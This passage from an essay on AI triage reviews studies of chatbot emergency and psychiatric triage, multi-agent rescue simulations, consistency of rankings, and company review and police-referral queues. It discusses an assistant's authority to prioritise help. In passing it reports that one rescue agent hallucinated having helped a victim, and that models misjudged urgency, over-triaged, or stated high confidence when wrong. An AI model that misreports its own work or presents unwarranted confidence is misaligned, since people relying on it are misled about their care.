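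Yamin and colleagues argue that the main difference is how cautious the models are, and that they differ less in medical knowledge. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient needs emergency care at p, and missing an emergency is r times as bad as a needless visit. Telling the patient to stay away has an expected cost of p × r, and sending them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Sending them is better when

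p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad, and to 9% if it is ten times as bad. Two models that both give the asthma patient a 30% chance of needing emergency care would therefore give opposite advice if one treated the errors as equally bad and the other treated a missed emergency as five times as bad.

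To measure knowledge separately from caution, the researchers asked each model in one conversation how likely a case was to be an emergency, and in another what it recommended. When one patient had an emergency and another did not, the models gave the emergency a higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. The researchers also told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

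This suggests a simple remedy, but it works better on some models than others. GPT-5-mini barely responded to such instructions when it used little or no reasoning, and the Claude models moved in the right direction but less far than instructed. Caution also doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's results. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Yamin and colleagues could not test the January version of the product because it was no longer available.

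The improvement on these cases is large, but the main comparison still rests on the same two emergency illnesses. The vignettes had also been public for months, so some newer models may have been trained on them. Models released after July 2026 may behave differently again.

### Psychiatric emergencies

A test with a wider range of emergencies gives a better idea of how often chatbots miss them, at least in psychiatry. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 112 vignettes to 15 models from eight companies, testing nearly all the models in late March 2026. The vignettes covered problems such as psychosis, eating disorders, withdrawal and confusion as well as suicidal thoughts. For each vignette, the models received all the relevant facts in one long message.

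| Right answer | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediately | 94% | – | 6% |

The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies and over-triaged 763 times. The models that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. As in the ChatGPT Health study, the missed cases often lacked a textbook sign. The models' explanations described the person as deteriorating badly, but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason not to send them for emergency care at once.

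The models stated high confidence in all 23 of these errors, but they did so in 96% of all their answers. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 errors would be rated high about a third of the time. A worried user therefore cannot use the rating to decide which advice to double-check. ChatGPT Health's ratings were not much more useful, averaging 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

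Removing the four-level scale and asking for a one-sentence recommendation changed little in a second run on 9 April, when the models caught 96% of the emergencies. The format effect in the asthma case may therefore be smaller elsewhere. But language models wrote both the vignettes and the messages, which had a median length of 564 words. A person in crisis is unlikely to write anything so complete. (Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing assistant.)

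### When the patient does the typing

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe a medical problem to a model themselves. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to list the conditions they had considered. Some participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

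| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and were less likely to identify a relevant condition.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and in nine of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care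 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Newer models might do better by asking for missing information, as OpenAI expects ChatGPT Health to do. Hua and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by giving 11 models cases in which the patient revealed the facts in stages. Even when told to be brief, safe and focused on what to do next, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the answers where that was the right response. Most of the other answers gave a recommendation too early. The scoring may be a little harsh, since it reduces each answer to one action. Someone who tells a chatbot only that they feel dizzy may get self-care tips and a list of reasons to call 911 before the questions it should have asked first.

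Bean and colleagues' participants were acting, which limits the result. A person with a real headache can feel whether it came on suddenly and does not have to remember it from a script. Replacing the participants with language models did not solve this problem, because the scores rose and only weakly matched those of real people. That is a reason for caution about the psychiatric test and the staged cases, since both relied on messages that language models wrote or rewrote.

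*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a hospital physician's commentary on the Bean and ChatGPT Health studies, concludes that patients should not yet use public chatbots for triage. That is sensible for someone who would otherwise call a nurse. But Bean and colleagues' control group suggests that people who would otherwise search the web would not have made better decisions about care by avoiding the chatbot.

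### What a test with one patient leaves out

All of these tests show the model one patient at a time. A model could get every case right and still fail to distinguish which of two emergencies should get the only ambulance, because it would give both the same answer. The probabilities that Yamin and colleagues collected come closest to a ranking, but they estimate only whether someone needs emergency care, not how urgently they need it or whether they could be saved. The kidney studies made models choose between two patients, but neither patient's chances depended on the next few minutes.

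The tests also count a needless visit only as an error in one person's advice, although much of the burden falls on other patients. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask an assistant about their symptoms and 20 have an emergency.

| Assistant | Emergencies sent to hospital | Needless emergency visits |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 48%, with 10% false alarms | about 10 | 98 |
| Catches 100%, with 28% false alarms | 20 | 274 |

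The more cautious assistant sends about 17 extra people to hospital for each extra emergency it catches. The real figure could be lower, because many people who consult a chatbot have milder complaints than the patients in the vignettes, and not everyone follows the advice. These visits do the most harm when the hospital is already full, as with over-triage after a disaster.

The right value of r therefore depends partly on how busy the hospital is, which the assistant usually doesn't know. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could supply a sample of reviewed cases and choose its own ratio. Evaluators could estimate how that choice affects other patients by adding the expected extra visits to the hospital's actual arrivals and simulating how much longer everyone would wait.

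## Which lessons carry over to an assistant that must choose whom to help first?

An AI assistant can talk to thousands of people at once, so one user's conversation rarely delays another's. Help becomes scarce when it depends on something the assistant cannot supply more of, such as a person who can visit, a team that reads flagged conversations, or a place at a clinic.

### A warden, a review team and a clinic

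Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to monitor messages from 40 elderly tenants overnight and tell the one warden on call where to go. At 9 p.m. during a heatwave, a man writes that he has fallen and cannot get up, though nothing hurts. A minute later, a woman in another building writes that she feels hot and muddled. The agent can answer both immediately, but the warden can visit only one at a time.

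AI companies face a similar shortage when they pass crisis conversations to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations that may involve violence. Trained staff escalate each case, dismiss it or give it a lower priority, and notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate, optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative. If a conversation raises a serious concern, a small team reviews it, ideally within an hour, and can send the named person a short message suggesting that they check in.

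The review queue could easily become very long. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI adds that finding a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false alarms. If its software caught 90% of the 1,500 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, reviewers would get 1,350 real cases and 9,985 false alarms. At five minutes each, these would take about 945 hours a week to read, which would require five or six reviewers on duty at all times. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI would need more than a thousand on duty at once. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up.

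An assistant's advice can also cause a shortage elsewhere. Suppose 100 people in one town ask it within an hour where to go with heat exhaustion. The clinic by the station can treat 40 people an hour and the one on the ring road can treat 60. Each conversation runs in a separate copy of the model with no access to the others, so every copy might recommend the station clinic. If they did, 60 people would still be waiting there after an hour while the other clinic stood empty.

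A dispatcher who saw all 100 requests would split them between the two clinics. The copies could approximate that split if each recommended the station clinic with a probability of 40%. Live waiting times would help too, but if every copy chose the clinic with the shorter wait, the crowd might move back and forth between them.

### Models as rescuers and planners

Few tests give a model more than one person to help. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (de Carvalho Silva and Macharet, 2025) describes one in which teams of language-model agents moved through simulated buildings. Each victim needed water, food, medicine or some combination, and was either urgent or not. The agents knew where everyone was and what each victim needed. They carried limited supplies and sent one another a message after every action.

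For comparison, agents ran the same missions under a fixed rule. Each agent went to the victim whose needs it could best meet, preferring nearby victims and skipping anyone a closer agent could fully help. The rule used urgency only to break ties.

The rule rescued 34 of 35 victims. The eight models averaged about 24, with scores ranging from 20 to 28.5. Some agents ended the mission early, got stuck in loops or followed each other into the same room, and one hallucinated that it had already helped someone. These were open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's strongest models could do.

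The models prioritized urgent victims more than the rule did. Every model's times, relative to the rule's, were better for urgent victims than for the others. The number of rescues did not reflect this, because the victims did not get worse while they waited and an urgent rescue counted the same as any other.

Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, gave better-known models a planning task. Five set-ups of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each had to find their own data and distribute 1,000 children's blood-lead test kits in each of three cities (Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C.). The researchers listed three high-risk areas in each city and counted how many of the nine appeared in a model's top three for that city.

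| Set-up | High-risk areas found, out of 9 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, Deep Research | 6 | 20 min |
| ChatGPT 5, Agent Mode | 5 | 23 min |
| Claude 4.5, Extended Thinking | 5 | 3 min |
| Claude 4.5, Deep Research | 3 | 12 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Deep Research | 2 | 3 min |

Some of the errors are hard to excuse. One Washington ZIP code had almost twice the lead prevalence of any other, yet two set-ups left it out of their top three. Models also cited old figures when newer ones were available, and relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving data. But the marking was partly unfair, because the prompt listed four factors without saying how to weigh them, while the researchers' score gave prevalence a fixed weight of one half. A model that gave more weight to reaching untested children could lose marks for a reasonable judgement.

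A newer test asks whether a model's rankings even agree with themselves. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used the records of 1,584 homeless households in St. Louis and 500 emergency patients. They repeatedly asked three small open models which of two cases should come first, and combined the answers into a ranking. Sometimes a model put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which no queue can satisfy. If r is the share of all groups of three that form such a circle, the consistency score for a long queue is about

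1 − 4r

A model that chose by coin toss would make a quarter of the groups circular and score 0. If 5% of the groups were circular, the score would be 0.8.

Pokharel and colleagues also compared the rankings from separate runs. Llama produced the fewest contradictions on all four sets of records. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four, but it produced the most contradictions on three. A hospital that checked only repeatability would have picked Qwen and missed its contradictions. Neither check shows whether a model ranked the right person first, since a model that always favoured the older patient would pass both.

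### Stating the principle

The lead study shows why an operator should tell an assistant what its ranking is for. AI companies' general rules will not settle that purpose. OpenAI summarises its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as "maximizing helpfulness and user freedom while minimizing the risk of harm". Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. Both tenants would get sound advice under that rule, but it does not cover where the agent should send the warden.

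The housing association could set its own principle, such as going first to whoever would lose most by waiting. It could then check that the agent follows this principle by comparing the agent's probability estimates with its recommendations, as Yamin and colleagues did. The same check on a human dispatcher would take far longer.

A principle for reporting users to the police is harder to state. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the country's AI minister about the perpetrator's ChatGPT account. OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because human reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. OpenAI later relaxed its criteria so that a user need not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that it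 would refer the account under the new criteria.

About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), and the premier of British Columbia has called for a national threshold for doing so. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports an allegation that investigators recommended telling the police but the public relations team overruled them. No court has ruled on that claim. A published threshold would make it easier to judge such decisions and to notice if a company's own interests had influenced them.

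Looser criteria will catch more real threats but also send the police more false alarms. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is high or low. Anthropic has reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has no published threshold, according to a blog post by Brinsa (2026), *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Companies have some reason to keep their exact criteria secret, because publishing them would help a person planning violence avoid triggering a report. They could still publish the general principle and the number of cases they reviewed.

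### Ranking by what help can change

Like an ambulance queue sorted by risk score, a review queue sorted by danger can put people whom the response won't help ahead of people it would. Suppose two self-harm conversations are waiting, and the reviewer can only alert a trusted contact. (In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.) One user has a 6% chance of attempting suicide tonight but has not named a contact, so a review would not lower the risk. The other has a 3% chance, which an alert would lower to 2%, so the reviewer should read that conversation first.

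Dispatchers have this problem less often, because they can send an ambulance to anyone they can locate. Ranking by benefit would also repeatedly pass over people who have nobody to name, some of whom may be the most isolated. It would be better to give reviewers something to offer these people, such as a direct transfer to a crisis line.

The answer key in the lead study does not measure benefit either. It adds together lead prevalence, the share of untested children and the share of residents with public health insurance. A neighbourhood where every child had already been tested could still rank highly, although extra kits there would find few new cases.

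Any estimate of benefit is less certain when it rests on typed messages. A call-taker can hear someone gasping, and the crew checks the caller's account on arrival. An assistant may be reading fiction, exaggeration or understatement, and it often never finds out which. The housing agent can judge messages more reliably than ChatGPT because it knows its tenants and can ask a neighbour to check on them.

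### Changing the order when the facts change

At 9:10, the agent asks both tenants how they are. The man answers clearly, but the woman's reply makes no sense. Confusion in the heat can be a sign of heatstroke, so the agent should call an ambulance and send the warden to her. Checking on everyone takes a control room a lot of staff time because clinicians have to make the calls, but an agent can easily message 40 people every ten minutes.

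Frequent checks help only if the model revises its assessment when the evidence changes. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which models read triage interviews turn by turn. On 50 simulated interviews, three clinicians waited for the later turns and scored 0.887 to 0.929 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model scored 0.295. As the title suggests, the models relied too heavily on the patient's first complaint. An agent with this fault would keep sending the warden to the man who fell, even if later reports showed that someone else needed help sooner.

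OpenAI has worked on a related problem, recognizing danger that becomes clear only over time. It gives ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context. OpenAI reports that these summaries improved its measure of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably passed mistakes on to ChatGPT.

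The opposite fault is changing the order when nothing has happened. If a model ranks the same tenants differently on each run, as the small models sometimes did, re-ranking every ten minutes could make the warden turn back halfway to someone's door. The agent could avoid this by keeping the current order unless it can cite a new fact.

### Telling people that they must wait

An assistant has less excuse for silence than the dispatchers in the Texas flood, who had to hang up to take the next call. It can immediately tell the man that the warden has gone to someone else, so that he can phone his daughter, and then keep talking to him.

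Before any reviewer has read the conversation, ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways for the user to reach that person first. This is good practice, provided the user understands that nobody is on the way yet, because a person who thinks help is coming may not look for it elsewhere.

The same is true of parents. OpenAI's parental controls can alert them if a teenager shows signs of acute distress. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Harm simulated child users. The Center said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) had covered a report of such failures in October. The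 Center is campaigning against these products and says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so an independent repeat would be valuable. If the finding holds, the promise of alerts may itself do harm, because parents who expect an alert may take its absence as a sign that their child is safe.

### A fallback that works without the model

The rescue study suggests that a fallback can be simple, since a short fixed rule beat every model. The warden could carry a printed list of tenants and an instruction to visit anyone confused, breathless or no longer replying first, then everyone else in the order they wrote. A timer could alert her if the agent did nothing for five minutes, in case it had quit or got stuck.

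London's dispatch failures affected one city, but a fault in a popular model could hit every organisation that uses it at once, and they would all fall back on the same emergency number. Another copy of that model would probably share the fault, so a different model is a better backup. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) examines disagreement between models as a signal that a person should review a patient's message. This method cannot catch an error that all the models make.

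### Pass everything on, or rank?

Emergency services have a strong claim to do the ranking themselves because they can see more of the demand, send a crew, and answer for their mistakes. A dispatcher may rank strangers because a public service has given them that job, and the public can question the rules. Nobody has asked ChatGPT to decide who gets the only free ambulance. If it discouraged someone from calling because another person seemed to be in more danger, it would create a hidden queue in front of the official one, and the separate copies of ChatGPT talking to the people in that queue could not compare their needs.

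An assistant that forwards every message is still choosing whom to help first. When Kerrville's two dispatchers faced 106 calls in an hour, forwarded messages would only have lengthened their queue, and without sorting, the dispatchers would probably have handled them in the order they arrived. An assistant could have saved them time by grouping likely duplicates and putting the most urgent messages first. It could also have told people who still had a way out to head for higher ground.

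The right amount of caution also changes in a surge. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on Nigerian primary care, scores the same decisions differently depending on how full hospitals are. When they have room, missing an emergency carries a penalty of 50 and a needless referral carries a small one. When they are nearly full, the penalty for needlessly sending someone to hospital at once rises to 8, and the penalty for missing an emergency is only moderate. The local health service should decide when an assistant switches from one set of penalties to the other.

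An assistant should rank people only for help that it has been asked to allocate by someone with authority over that help, and it should never use its ranking to hold back an emergency call. The housing association employs the warden, so it can let the agent direct her, but the agent has no authority over ambulances. It should call one for the confused woman, pass on what she wrote and when, and let the ambulance service decide her place in its queue.
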